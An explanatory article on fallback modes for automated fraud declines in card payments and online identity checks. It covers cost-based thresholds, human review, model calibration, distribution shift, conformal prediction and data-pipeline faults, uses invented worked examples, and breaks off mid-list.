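# Fallback modes for automated fraud rejection: when to suspend automatic declines and what takes their place

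## What is an automatic fraud decline, and what does a fallback mode change?

An automatic fraud decline, or auto-decline, occurs when a system refuses a payment or an applicant because a machine-learning model's score crosses a threshold, with no human decision. Banks, payment processors, merchants and identity-checking services all use auto-declines, largely because of timing. According to *Payment fraud detection*, a guide by the payment processor Stripe, the score has to arrive while the customer waits at the checkout, but the dispute that reveals a fraud often comes weeks later. A fallback mode is a predefined way of deciding that replaces the normal automatic decisions while they are unreliable or unavailable. It might send doubtful payments to human reviewers, ask customers for more proof, or apply a few simple rules. How much it can change depends on the company's place in the payment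 chain.

### The path of a card payment

Suppose somebody buys shoes online for €80. The merchant's site sends the card details to a payment processor, which handles the merchant's card payments. The processor (or the acquirer, the merchant's bank) forwards the request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. According to Stripe's *Card authorization explained*, the issuer checks that the card is valid and that the customer has enough money or credit for the purchase. The issuer's answer is then sent back to the merchant.

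Fraud models can score a payment at nearly every stage of this route. The merchant can score the order with its own software before the request leaves the site. The processor can also score it. Stripe's fraud system, Radar, scores each card payment, and the sample record of a blocked payment in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* has the status "not sent to network", so the issuer never receives the request. Visa scores every transaction on its network in real time and gives the issuer the score and a tool for writing decline rules, but the issuer decides whether to decline. The issuer also has automated systems and models that weigh the customer's spending habits, the account balance and the card data, according to Stripe's *Card declines*.

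A payment can be blocked even after the customer's bank approves it. Banks sometimes approve a payment when the customer typed the wrong security code, because they consider many other factors. Merchants can turn on a built-in rule, listed in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, that blocks such a payment unless Stripe rates it as low risk.

A buyer whose card is declined usually can't tell which company refused it, and the merchant often can't either. Card issuers return most declines under a generic code and discuss the details only with the cardholder, and Stripe asks merchants to present suspected-fraud declines as generic ones too. A fallback mode that suspends only the processor's automatic declines sends those payments on to the issuer, whose model may still refuse them.

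### Remote identity checks

Opening an account online involves a similar chain, but the checks are on a person rather than a payment. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, divides the process into three steps. Resolution establishes which unique person the applicant claims to be. Validation confirms that the document and its details are authentic and accurate. Verification confirms that the applicant is the person the document was issued to.

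Software can stop the applicant at any of these steps. Stripe's *Verification checks* describes a system that tests whether the photo is legible while the user is still taking it, compares the image with known templates of forged documents, and checks the barcode against the printed text. The system combines machine-learning models with simpler automated checks and human reviewers. Another model scores how closely the selfie matches the portrait on the document, and the system treats the two faces as different people if the score is below the threshold.

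NIST limits the two errors this can cause. The system may wrongly match two different people in at most 1 of 10,000 comparisons, and may fail to match a genuine applicant in at most 1 of 100. A service with 10,000 honest applicants could therefore turn away 100 of them at the selfie stage and still comply. NIST also requires a single fixed threshold for everyone. Where a service searches a whole database of faces for duplicates, NIST permanently bars automatic declines. A human must confirm the match before the service declines an enrolment, since the "duplicate" may be a twin.

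### Scores, thresholds and actions

A fraud score is a number that rises with the estimated likelihood of fraud. A threshold is the score at which a system starts treating a case differently. According to Stripe's documentation, Stripe's Radar scores payments from 0 to 99. By default, it allows payments with elevated risk (65 to 74) and blocks those with high risk (75 or above). In Stripe's sample records, a payment with a score of 23 goes through normally, one with 68 goes through but is queued for manual review, and one with 92 is blocked before it reaches the card network.

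According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the company is retiring the rule that blocks on this score in favour of settings such as "maximize protection" or "maximize revenue", which use separate models and manage their own thresholds. The old default levels still illustrate the principle, but they don't apply to other companies. Bambora, another payment provider, rejects anything above 60 by default, and about 90% of its orders score below 5, according to its *Risk thresholds*. A score of 62 would pass at Stripe and fail at Bambora, but that doesn't show which company is stricter, because the two scales come from different models.

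When a payment gets a high fraud score, a company can decline it, approve it, or ask for a step-up, meaning further proof from the customer. For online card payments, the usual step-up is 3D Secure, a check by the customer's bank that often runs unnoticed but sometimes requires the customer to confirm the payment. A successful check typically moves liability for fraud from the merchant to the bank. But some cards and wallets don't support 3D Secure, and Stripe warns that using it indiscriminately may lower the share of customers who complete their purchase.

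Review means that a person looks at the case. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, a payment in Stripe's review queue has typically gone through already, so the reviewer chooses between leaving it alone and refunding it. This works for shoes still in the warehouse but works badly for a gift card code that the buyer received at once.

A hold closes this gap. The bank approves the payment and sets the money aside, but the merchant doesn't collect ("capture") it until somebody has checked the order. The hold needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. Adyen, another large processor, gives merchants who delay capture up to seven calendar days to reject a payment, according to *Case management*, the guide to its review tool. If nobody acts, the system accepts the payment.

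### Two kinds of error

A false decline is the refusal of a legitimate payment or person. Missed fraud is the opposite error, in which a fraudulent case gets through. Lowering the decline threshold catches more fraud but also refuses more honest customers, and raising it does the reverse. Better models and data reduce false declines for a given level of missed fraud, but no threshold brings both errors to zero.

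Because fraud is rare, a system with a small error rate among honest customers can still block far more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. Stripe gives the example of a business where 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and the system wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, 1,000 would be fraudulent, and the system would block 9,990 legitimate ones. Even if it also caught every fraudulent payment, only about one decline in eleven would be correct.

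For an example with more favourable numbers, imagine a processor whose figures are all invented for illustration. It handles 1,000,000 payments a day and auto-declines 10,000 of them, 8,000 fraudulent and 2,000 legitimate. An approved fraud costs €100, a wrong decline €25 and a human review €5. The decline precision, i.e. the share of auto-declined cases that really are fraudulent, is 80%. The wrong declines cost €50,000 a day. Approving all 10,000 payments instead would save that sum and add €800,000 in fraud losses, so this processor has no reason to give up auto-decline on a normal day. (The other 990,000 payments will contain some missed fraud too; the example leaves open how much.)

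### What changes in a fallback mode, and what stays

The processor's calculation is valid only while the 80% figure is accurate. When something makes that figure unreliable, a fallback mode changes the action that follows a high score, or ignores the score altogether. The other fraud controls can stay the same. The table shows an illustrative design based on Stripe's old default levels.

| Case | Normal operation | Fallback mode |
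|---|---|---|
| Score below 65 | Approve | Approve |
| Score 65 to 74 | Approve, review some | Approve, review some |
| Score 75 or above | Decline | Step-up; if impossible, hold and review |
| Card reported stolen | Decline | Decline |
| Payment forbidden by law | Decline | Decline |

The last two rows are hard blocks: refusals that rest on a recorded fact or a legal prohibition. They don't depend on the model, so a fault in the model gives no reason to lift them. Stripe has separate decline codes for lost cards, stolen cards, entries on a merchant's block list and violations of law or programme rules, next to a code for payments that Stripe merely suspects. (A hard block is a narrower thing than what the industry calls a "hard decline". That term covers any refusal where a retry is pointless, and the examples in Stripe's *Credit card declines* include expired cards.)

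In practice, the distinction is less clear than the table suggests. Stripe's generic code covers both refusals for unknown reasons and blocks by Radar, so anyone who wants to suspend only the model's declines needs an internal record of the reason for each refusal. Block lists can also reflect the model's scores indirectly. When a reviewer refunds a payment and reports it as fraud, Stripe adds the card and email address to the merchant's block list. If the reviewer trusted a bad score, the mistaken entry looks like established fact and stays on the list after the fallback ends.

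How automatic declines are suspended also matters. The crudest method is a rule that allows every payment, but a broad allow rule written in a hurry during an incident could remove far more protection than its author intended. At Stripe, an allow rule overrides the default rules and any custom rules that match the same payments, which is why the company advises merchants to use allow rules sparingly.

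Some automatic switches increase declines instead of suspending them. Dynamic risk thresholds, another Stripe control, block additional payments while a merchant is under attack and return to the usual level afterwards. This makes sense if fraud attempts have increased and the risk score is still reliable, but if the score is unreliable, a stricter threshold produces more false declines.

### Triggers, and failing open or closed

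A trigger is a measured condition that starts a fallback mode. There are four main ones:

- **Low confidence:** the model is too unsure about a group of cases to decline them alone, e.g. because decline precision there has fallen below the break-even precision, the level under which declining costs more than approving.
- **Poor input:** data that the model needs are missing, out of date or unusable, such as a blurred passport photo.
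- **Changed error rates:** a model update leads to more false declines or more missed fraud at the same threshold.
- **Unavailable provider:** the scoring service, or a company that supplies data to it, doesn't answer in time.

Low confidence or a blurred photo may affect a single case, which the processor can treat differently from the rest. An outage can affect every payment at once, and without a score the table above is of little use. The processor then has to choose between letting cases through unchecked, which engineers call failing open, and refusing them, which they call failing closed.

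Companies make this choice in advance, in their settings. A business that issues cards through Stripe can approve or decline each purchase from its own server, but it must answer within two seconds. If it doesn't, Stripe approves or declines the purchase using the business's timeout setting, or its backup rules if it has set them up (*Issuing real-time authorizations*). Checkout.com, which offers a similar service, fails closed by automatically declining the purchase if the business doesn't answer in time (*Relay authorization requests*). Adyen's seven-day hold fails open when a person, rather than a server, doesn't answer.

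Suppose the imaginary processor's scoring service is down for one hour, and payments arrive evenly over the day. If the processor fails open, about 417 payments that it would have declined go through. Some 333 of them are fraudulent, at a cost of roughly €33,000. If it fails closed, it refuses all of the nearly 41,700 payments in that hour, almost all of them legitimate. At €25 each, that costs about €1 million. These sums are rough, because many refused customers would try again later, and fraudsters who noticed the open hour would send more than their usual share. Still, the estimated cost of failing closed is about thirty times higher. Failing open also lets the issuer run its own checks, which a refused payment never reaches.

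The balance may well be different for identity checks. An impostor who is wrongly accepted can use the account for months. An honest applicant can usually wait until the next day, so the application can often be put on hold, whereas a shop checkout can only accept or decline.

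## When is a model too unsure to decline on its own?

A model is too unsure to decline a payment on its own when another action has a lower expected cost. The threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs and whether someone is available to review the case, so no single confidence level, such as 90%, suits every company.

### Break-even precision

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, F the loss from approving a fraud, and G the loss from declining a legitimate payment. Approving costs pF on average, because the loss arises only if the payment is fraudulent. Declining costs (1 − p)G on average. Declining is therefore cheaper when

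pF > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G / (F + G).

The fraction on the right is the break-even precision. With the imaginary processor's figures, F = €100 and G = €25, it is 25/125, or 20%. If the processor can only approve or decline, it should decline a payment that is 30% likely to be fraudulent, although seven in ten such declines will be wrong. Approving would cost €30 on average, and declining would cost €17.50.

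A wrong refusal can do more damage in an identity check than on a card payment, for example by locking someone out of the account their wages are paid into. If G is €400 and F is still €100 (also invented), the break-even precision rises to 400/500, or 80%. A model that is accurate enough to decline card payments may be far too inaccurate to lock people out of their accounts.

Both results are only as accurate as the estimate of G. A refused customer may pay with another card a minute later or may never come back, and companies rarely know which. If the processor can't tell whether a wrong decline costs €25 or €100, its break-even precision is somewhere between 20% and 50%. F varies too, since a fraudulent €1,000 order costs more than a fraudulent €80 one. With F at €1,000 and G still at €25, the break-even precision is only 2.4%. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with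 Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each case its own cost of error.

### Adding a human reviewer

Now suppose the processor can also send a payment to a reviewer, who costs €5 and is always right. (Real reviewers make mistakes and run out of time.) Review costs €5 whatever the value of p. Approving costs €100 × p, which is less than €5 if p is below 5%. Declining costs €25 × (1 − p), which is less than €5 if p is above 80%. The cheapest policy has three parts:

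- approve below 5%
- review from 5% to 80%
- decline above 80%

In general, if a review costs R, the review band runs from R/F to 1 − R/G. The band disappears once R exceeds FG/(F + G), which is €20 for this processor. In the identity example, where a wrong lockout costs €400, the service should decline without human review only above 98.75%.

A classifier can be allowed to withhold an answer when its uncertainty is high. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) credits this idea to C. K. Chow, who studied such classifiers in 1970. Researchers call it the reject option, or selective prediction, where "reject" means refusing to answer, not turning down a customer. The fewer cases the system answers, the more accurate its remaining answers should be, provided that it leaves out the cases it would probably get wrong.

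The same trade-off appears when the processor's 10,000 daily auto-declines are split into score bands. The split below is invented, like the other figures.

| Score band | Payments | Fraudulent | Cost if declined | Cost if approved | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 99 | 6,000 | 5,880 (98%) | €3,000 | €588,000 | €30,000 |
| 90 to 94 | 3,000 | 2,000 (67%) | €25,000 | €200,000 | €15,000 |
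| 85 to 89 | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | €22,000 | €12,000 | €5,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 (80%) | €50,000 | €800,000 | €50,000 |

Declining everything and reviewing everything cost the same on the totals alone. It is better to decline only the top band and review the other two, which costs €23,000 a day. Decline precision averages 80% but is only 12% in the lowest band, so declining there costs more than approving.

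Without reviewers, the processor's best policy is instead to decline the top two bands and approve the lowest, at a cost of €40,000. More generally, the fraud probability above which it should decline a payment falls from 80% to 20%. A payment with a 50% chance of fraud should go to review if reviewers are on shift. If nobody is, the processor should decline it, because declining costs €12.50 on average and approving costs €50. As long as the probabilities are sound, the processor should therefore decline more payments automatically when it has no reviewers.

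A system has to account for which reviewers are available when it makes a decision. Alves and colleagues set the limits on each reviewer's workload at that moment, so the model doesn't need retraining when the rota changes. Some other designs train the model together with the rule for deferring to humans, which lets the model specialise in the cases it will keep. Leitão and colleagues warn that such a system is brittle, because if the fraud analysts become unavailable, the model has to decide the cases its training neglected.

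### From scores to probabilities

The arithmetic so far takes p as given, but a fraud score isn't necessarily a probability. In the table above, 67% of the payments that scored 90 were fraudulent, not 90%.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, write perfect calibration as P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s between 0 and 1. If Y = 1 stands for fraud, this means that exactly 90% of payments with a score of 0.9 are fraudulent.

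The simplest way to turn a score into a probability is to group past payments with known outcomes by score band and use each band's share of fraud as the probability. Researchers often summarise the remaining mismatch as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted and observed share of fraud, weighted by the number of payments in each group.

Calibration matters because the cost rule treats p as the true probability of fraud. Suppose a model assigns a fraud probability of 85% to a group of payments of which only 15% are fraudulent. The rule declines them, at an average cost of €21.25 per payment. Approving them would have cost an average of €15, and reviewing them €5.

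A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a particular group. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) takes up this problem from research on fairness. Suppose payments with a score of 0.90 are fraudulent 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for domestic cards and 60% for the one card in seven that is foreign. The score puts the foreign cards above the 80% line, although they belong in the review queue.

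### Near the threshold, unfamiliar, or less certain everywhere

"Low confidence" can describe a single doubtful payment or a change in the whole day's traffic. The right fallback depends on which it is.

| Signal | Likely meaning | Fallback it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probability close to a threshold | Similar cases in the training data had mixed outcomes | Review or step-up for this case |
| Input unlike the training data | The model has little basis for any score, high or low | Hold, review or step-up for this case, even if the score is high |
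| Average confidence falls across all traffic | The mix of payments, or fraud itself, may have changed | Investigation, then suspension of auto-decline in the affected score bands |

The usual reason a model is too unsure to decline a purchase on its own is that the score is near the threshold, and this requires no change to the rest of the system. Leitão and colleagues describe merchants' fraud teams in which analysts see only a small fraction of purchases, such as the most difficult 5%.

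An unfamiliar input is more dangerous because the score may look normal. Suppose a new type of digital wallet appears. A model made of decision trees will still sort the payment into one of its branches and return a score based on older, different payments. According to *MACEst* (2021), which presents a method for estimating confidence, low confidence should mean either that there is too little relevant data or that predictions for similar inputs are error-prone. An ordinary fraud score doesn't distinguish between the two.

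*Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* proposes a separate check that flags inputs too far from the training data, because confidence scores may be badly calibrated there. Human review makes sense for these cases because people can learn from a few examples and use information the model can't, such as the news that a wallet has just launched.

A fall in average confidence affects the whole system. *MACEst* suggests automatically retraining the model if average confidence drops below a set level. The processor should track this average separately for declined payments, because a large fall among them would barely change the overall figure. If the mean probability among its 10,000 auto-declines fell from 80% to 50%, the mean across all 1,000,000 payments would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

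Even then, the cause may be harmless, such as a holiday season that brings unusual but honest purchases. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmful changes from harmless ones for tabular foundation models, which make predictions on a new table of data without the usual training on it.

The method keeps a small set of older cases with known outcomes, called the anchor. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay accurate on the anchor while contradicting the model's original predictions on a new batch. If the batch resembles the old data, these goals conflict and the error on the anchor stays high. If the batch is different, the model can change its predictions there with little loss of accuracy on the anchor, so an unusually low anchor error triggers the alarm.

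Across 14 data sets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful changes and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen test level and K is the number of calibration rounds. With α at 5% and 99 rounds, the limit is 6%. The proof that it detects harmful changes is weaker because it covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks checked met the proof's condition. The alarm applies to a whole batch, so it can support suspending auto-decline for a period but can't identify the payments the model got wrong.

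### Why a model can stay confident while it is wrong

All these signals come from the inputs or the model's own output. A model's confidence depends on how clearly similar cases in the training data fell on one side of the boundary between fraudulent and legitimate cases. It doesn't indicate whether that boundary is still in the right place.

Suppose most gift-card purchases made at night from a new phone were fraudulent in the past, so the model gives such purchases a 95% probability of fraud. Then a phone maker offers every phone buyer a discount on gift cards until midnight. Thousands of honest customers now produce the same data as the fraudsters did, and the model still returns 95%.

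Kivimäki and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes, but each kind of payment is as risky as before.
- **Label shift:** the overall share of fraud changes, but fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before.
- **Concept shift:** the same input now has a different probability of fraud, as in the gift-card example.

They name fraud detection as a typical setting for concept shift, because fraudsters adapt. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) notes that the three can occur together in data collected over time.

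In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. They proposed temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. Kivimäki's *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025) cites *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that calibration typically deteriorates under covariate shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) still describes this as a frequent failure.

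*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 7.1 to 8.1 percentage points for credit-risk models tested across time. Recalibration removed between 64% and 93% of that error. But it used outcomes from the test period itself, which a lender wouldn't have had yet, and the paper presents it as a diagnosis rather than a usable correction. A payment company also lacks recent outcomes while it waits for disputes to come in.

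*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) reports a more drastic failure in models that detect illicit Bitcoin transactions. Maganti trained the models on the first 34 of 49 time steps. After step 42, when a dark market shut down, every model's performance collapsed. One of them, a neural network that uses the links between transactions, caught 83% of the illicit transactions at step 35, 36% at step 42 and under 6% at step 43. Under 1% of the transactions it flagged at step 43 were illicit, far below the 20% precision the imaginary processor needs to break even. A standard measure of change in the inputs stayed almost flat, and temperature scaling made practically no difference.

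Maganti attributes the collapse to label shift, since the share of illicit transactions fell from over 11% to as little as 0.3%. This can't be the whole explanation, because at step 49 the share was back at 11.8%, yet the network caught only 4% of the illicit transactions. Only 2% of those it flagged were illicit, which is worse than a random selection would have done. The illicit transactions themselves had probably changed, which a measure taken over all transactions can easily miss. A new threshold wouldn't have helped much, as the network performed poorly in the late period even at the best one. This is a single-author preprint about one data set, and Bitcoin laundering differs from card fraud, but it does show that the inputs may give little warning of a collapse.

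Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, used about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud data set to test whether monitoring without outcomes would detect artificial changes. It detected every change that involved the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud. Better monitoring of the same kind couldn't fix this, since the inputs contain no trace of such a change. Nguyen and colleagues' alarm has the same limit, because it treats a batch as normal if its inputs come from the same distribution as before.

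### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction looks like a way around these problems, because its guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Instead of one answer with a probability, it gives a set of plausible answers. In a common version, the company takes the following steps:

1. It sets aside payments with known outcomes that the model didn't train on.
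2. For each of them, it measures how badly the model's output fitted the truth, for example as 1 minus the probability of the correct answer.
3. It finds the value that 95% of these misfits don't exceed, with a small correction for the sample size.
4. For a new payment, it tries out both answers, "fraud" and "legitimate", and keeps each one whose misfit is no larger than that value.

The set may then contain one answer, both or neither. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025), which applies the idea to software tools, treats an empty set as a sign that the case resembles no known class, and a set with several answers as a sign of uncertainty. A payment company could decline automatically only when the set contains "fraud" alone, and use review or step-up authentication when the set is empty or contains both answers.

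At least 95% of the sets are guaranteed to contain the true answer, on average over all payments. This guarantee requires old and new payments to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Even when that condition holds, the guarantee doesn't limit the share of declines that are wrong. With 1,000,000 payments a day, it permits 50,000 wrong sets, and all 10,000 of the processor's auto-declines could be among them. A company can do better by calibrating separately on legitimate payments so that at most, say, 0.2% of them receive the set "fraud". This would cap the processor's false declines at about 2,000 a day. It still wouldn't guarantee any level of decline precision, because on a day without fraud there could be 2,000 declines, all of them false.

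Exchangeability fails as soon as the data shift. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows how to restore guarantees of this type under covariate shift by reweighting the calibration cases. The weights come from the likelihood ratio, which measures how common each kind of payment is now relative to the calibration data. The paper calls the problem "hopeless" if this ratio is unknown and can behave arbitrarily. Concept shift is worse still, because reweighting old cases doesn't update their outcomes.

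Leitão and colleagues point out that a company can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it didn't decline it. Automatic declines therefore keep out of the calibration data exactly the high-scoring payments for which the company wants a guarantee. Reweighting can't help, because there are no old cases in that region to give more weight to. The company has to get such cases another way, such as random release, which lets through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise decline.

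### Estimating decline precision without outcomes

Confidence-based performance estimation is a way to estimate how well a model is doing before any outcomes arrive. The version by Kivimäki and colleagues estimates precision as the average calibrated score of the flagged cases. If the processor's 10,000 auto-declines have an average calibrated score of 0.80, the method estimates that 8,000 are fraudulent.

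It also produces a 95% confidence interval for decline precision, which would run from about 79.2% to 80.8% if each of the 10,000 payments had a probability of exactly 0.80. This interval covers only chance variation and assumes that the probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, the interval will still be narrow, but it will be centered on the wrong precision.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight tabular data sets, each with one test set similar to the training data and one that had shifted. On the similar data, the precision estimates were off by at most 1.4 percentage points. On the shifted data, six of the eight estimates were still within about 6 points. In the worst case, data from the tutoring platform ASSISTments, true precision fell from 93.3% to 51.3%, but the estimate stayed near 89%, 37.5 points too high. An identity service with a break-even precision of 80%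 that relied on that estimate would have kept its automatic refusals running even though almost half of them were wrong.

Across the data sets, the correlation between calibration error and the error in estimated precision was 0.98. Relying on the method therefore requires knowing whether the model is still calibrated, which is no easier to check without outcomes than whether it is still precise.

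Białek and colleagues address part of the problem by recalibrating to the new data. They train a second model to tell recent cases from older ones and use it to give more weight to older cases that resemble the recent ones. They then recalibrate the scores with those weights and average as before. For precision, they prove that the estimation error can't exceed the calibration error on the new data. The method beat its competitors in 959 combinations of models and US census data, and they suggest that such estimates could trigger a fail-safe.

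Census respondents, however, don't change their behaviour to fool a classifier. Several of the researchers work at the monitoring company NannyML. According to its documentation, *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation*, the method gives inaccurate results under concept drift and will probably fail if the new data include kinds of input that were absent before.

No cleverer method can remove the need for such assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that any method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa, because the same unlabelled data are compatible with both. Suppose the imaginary processor's auto-declines double overnight, from 10,000 to 20,000:

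- If twice as many payments of the same suspicious kinds have arrived, decline precision is still 80%.
- If fraud has become more common but looks the same, the number of wrong declines stays at about 2,000, and precision rises to 90%.
- If a sale has led 10,000 honest customers to shop like fraudsters, precision falls to 40%, and the processor should send the payments to review if it can.

Solozobov describes this problem as circular, because confidence-based estimation depends on calibration, which a changed fraud pattern destroys. The estimates are then usually too high, just when the company most needs them to be accurate. They are therefore more useful for starting a fallback mode than for ruling one out. If the estimated precision of a score band drops below break-even, the processor has good reason to stop automatic declines in that band while it investigates. If the estimate stays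 at 80%, the processor still needs real outcomes to check it.

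## What should happen when the input is missing, stale or of poor quality?

Missing, stale or unreadable input is not grounds to decline a case as fraud, so the system should first look for better evidence. A check can find evidence of fraud, evidence of legitimacy, or too little evidence to tell. A single fraud score does not separate these three results, because the model returns a number even when it has little evidence. A high score may mean that somebody swapped the portrait in a passport, or that the photo of the passport is too blurred to show the portrait.

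### Why insufficient evidence isn't evidence of fraud

In another invented example, 2% of an identity service's applicants use forged documents, and one applicant sends a blurred photo. If forgers and honest applicants send blurred photos equally often, the probability that this applicant's document is forged stays at 2%. If forgers send them three times as often, the probability rises to about 5.8%. With a break-even precision of 80%, as in the earlier lockout example, the service should decline on blur alone only if forgers send blurred photos at least 196 times as often as honest applicants.

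The same reasoning applies to payments. A processor that knows nothing about a payment should treat it as an average one. Even if the processor misses as much fraud each day as it catches, only 1.6% of all payments are fraudulent, far below the 20% precision at which its declines break even.

Some fraudsters block the script that collects data about their device, so a payment without device data may be more likely to be fraudulent. The processor can estimate how much more likely from past payments. But if the script breaks, data go missing for honest customers too, and that estimate no longer applies. The system therefore needs different codes for a value that the customer withheld, a value that doesn't exist and a lookup that failed.

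A company can withhold approval when it has insufficient evidence. A bank, for example, shouldn't open an account for somebody it can't identify. But if it turns an applicant away only because it couldn't read their document, it should let them try again, keep them off its block list and leave the case out of the fraud examples used to train the next model.

### How a failed lookup becomes a wrong decline

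Suppose the processor's model uses the age of the customer's account, because new accounts are riskier. For each payment, a program looks up the customer in a separate table, an operation that engineers call a join. Then another team changes the format of the customer numbers, and the join finds no match. Because the model requires a number, the program fills the gap with zero, and a customer of eight years appears to have signed up today.

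*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. A mismatched identifier sets some users' listening activity to zero, so the model rates active listeners as likely to leave.

Suppose the processor's join fails for 10% of payments, or 100,000 in a day. Normally the model would decline 1,000 of these, of which 800 are fraudulent. The false zeros push another 5,000 over the threshold, and only 50 of those are fraudulent. The processor can deal with the 6,000 payments in four ways:

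| Response | Wrong declines | Approved frauds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline them all | 5,150 | 0 | €128,750 |
| Approve them all | 0 | 850 | €85,000 |
| Review them all | 0 | 0 | €30,000 |
| Restore the account ages and score again | 200 | 50 | €10,000 |

Declining is the most expensive response, but the processor might not see this in its overall figures. Precision across all 15,000 declines that day is still 54%, well above break-even, but it is 14% among the payments with a failed join. The processor therefore has to monitor those payments separately.

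Inserting the typical account age instead of zero would cause a different error, because new accounts would look established and more fraud would get through. Marking the value as missing is safer, but only if the model's training data contained similar gaps. If the only payments without an account age in that data were guest purchases, the model will treat a long-standing customer as a guest when the value is missing. A backup model trained without account age avoids this problem.

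Stale values are harder to spot than missing ones because the field is still filled in. If the count of a card's recent payments is 40 minutes out of date, it won't include a burst of purchases a thief made in that time. If the list of a customer's known devices dates from yesterday, the system will treat the phone she registered this morning as unknown.

### Four checks on the data

Companies can catch many of these faults long before disputes come in. The examples in the table are illustrative.

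| Check | Example of a fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-value rate | Account age is missing for 10% of payments instead of 0.1% | Suspend auto-decline for those payments; use a backup model, step-up or review |
| Freshness | The device list is a day old instead of a minute old | Suspend declines that depend on the list until it is up to date |
| Range | Amounts arrive in cents instead of euros, so €80 becomes €8,000 | Discard the value, treat it as missing and correct the unit |
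| Agreement between training and live values | New code counts account age in months, but the model learned from days | Return to the old code and score the affected payments again |

If a company counts missing values after the program has filled the gaps, the rate is always zero. A simple range check would also accept the false account ages of zero, because some customers really did sign up today. To catch the error, the processor would have to notice that the share of zeros had jumped.

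Leest and colleagues use records that many data systems already keep: a flag set for each missing value before the program fills the gap, a flag for each failed join, the age of each stored table and the code version. To check that the training code and the live code agree, a company can save the raw data behind a sample of live payments, run the training code on it and compare the results with the values the model received.

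If the missing-value rate jumps, the processor needs a fallback mode for every payment that lacks the value. But the size of a fault is a poor measure of the damage it does. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in a single value may affect it badly.

### Estimating the damage before outcomes arrive

When account ages suddenly fall, either many new customers have arrived or the lookup has failed. The difference matters for any estimate of the model's performance. Leest and colleagues showed this with the music service, using the F1 score, which combines a model's precision with the share of true cases it catches.

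They first simulated a real fall in listening. Reweighting older cases to resemble the new ones, as some methods in the previous section do, gave an F1 estimate that was off by only 1 percentage point. They then simulated a failed join that set half of the users' activity to zero. The same method was off by 16 points, which is worse than assuming that nothing had changed (9 points). A technique that assumes the users are the same and only their recorded data have changed was off by 5 points for the failed join but 41 for the real fall.

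Inputs alone can't show which assumption is right, so Leest and colleagues add information from the data pipeline. Applied to the processor, the method would work as follows:

1. Take older payments with known outcomes.
2. Find out from the pipeline's records which step has changed and how often it fails.
3. Damage the older payments in the same way, for example by setting the account age to zero in 10% of them.
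4. Weight them to match today's mix of customers, using only data that the fault didn't touch. If foreign cards have gone from 10% to 20% of payments, each older foreign-card payment counts twice.
5. Run the model on them and compare its answers with the known outcomes.
6. Repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference is the estimated benefit of that repair.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public data sets from the TableShift benchmark, and on data about music subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. They simulated the faults in data that had real differences between older and newer cases. When values were missing, the method's F1 estimates on the twelve data sets were off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. For subscriptions, the corresponding errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points. For loan defaults,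 however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than the method, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.4.

The estimated benefit of a repair may be more useful in practice because it helps engineers decide what to fix first. In a simulated twelve-week run on the subscription data, a join failed for a substantial share of users in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. A faulty list of payment types did the most damage that week. But in week 8, the method missed a sharp drop in performance that was unrelated to the simulated faults and coincided with a near doubling of cancellations.

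That miss points to the method's main limit for fraud detection. Like any reweighting of older cases, it keeps their outcomes, so the estimate won't reflect a new fraud tactic. Most of the experiments also assume engineers have already identified the faults, and none used fraud data. The method could still help a payment company judge whether a known fault justifies a fallback mode.

### Blurred documents and dark selfies

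In remote identity checks, the input depends on the applicant's camera. Blur smears the fine print, so a genuine document can look like a poor copy. Glare covers text or a hologram. Cropping may cut off the machine-readable lines that the software compares with the printed details, and low light hides the facial features needed for the selfie comparison. Forgery-detection software may give any of these images a high fraud score.

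A separate quality score prevents this. It measures only whether the image is good enough to judge. If it isn't, the system ignores the forgery score and asks for better evidence, preferably in this order:

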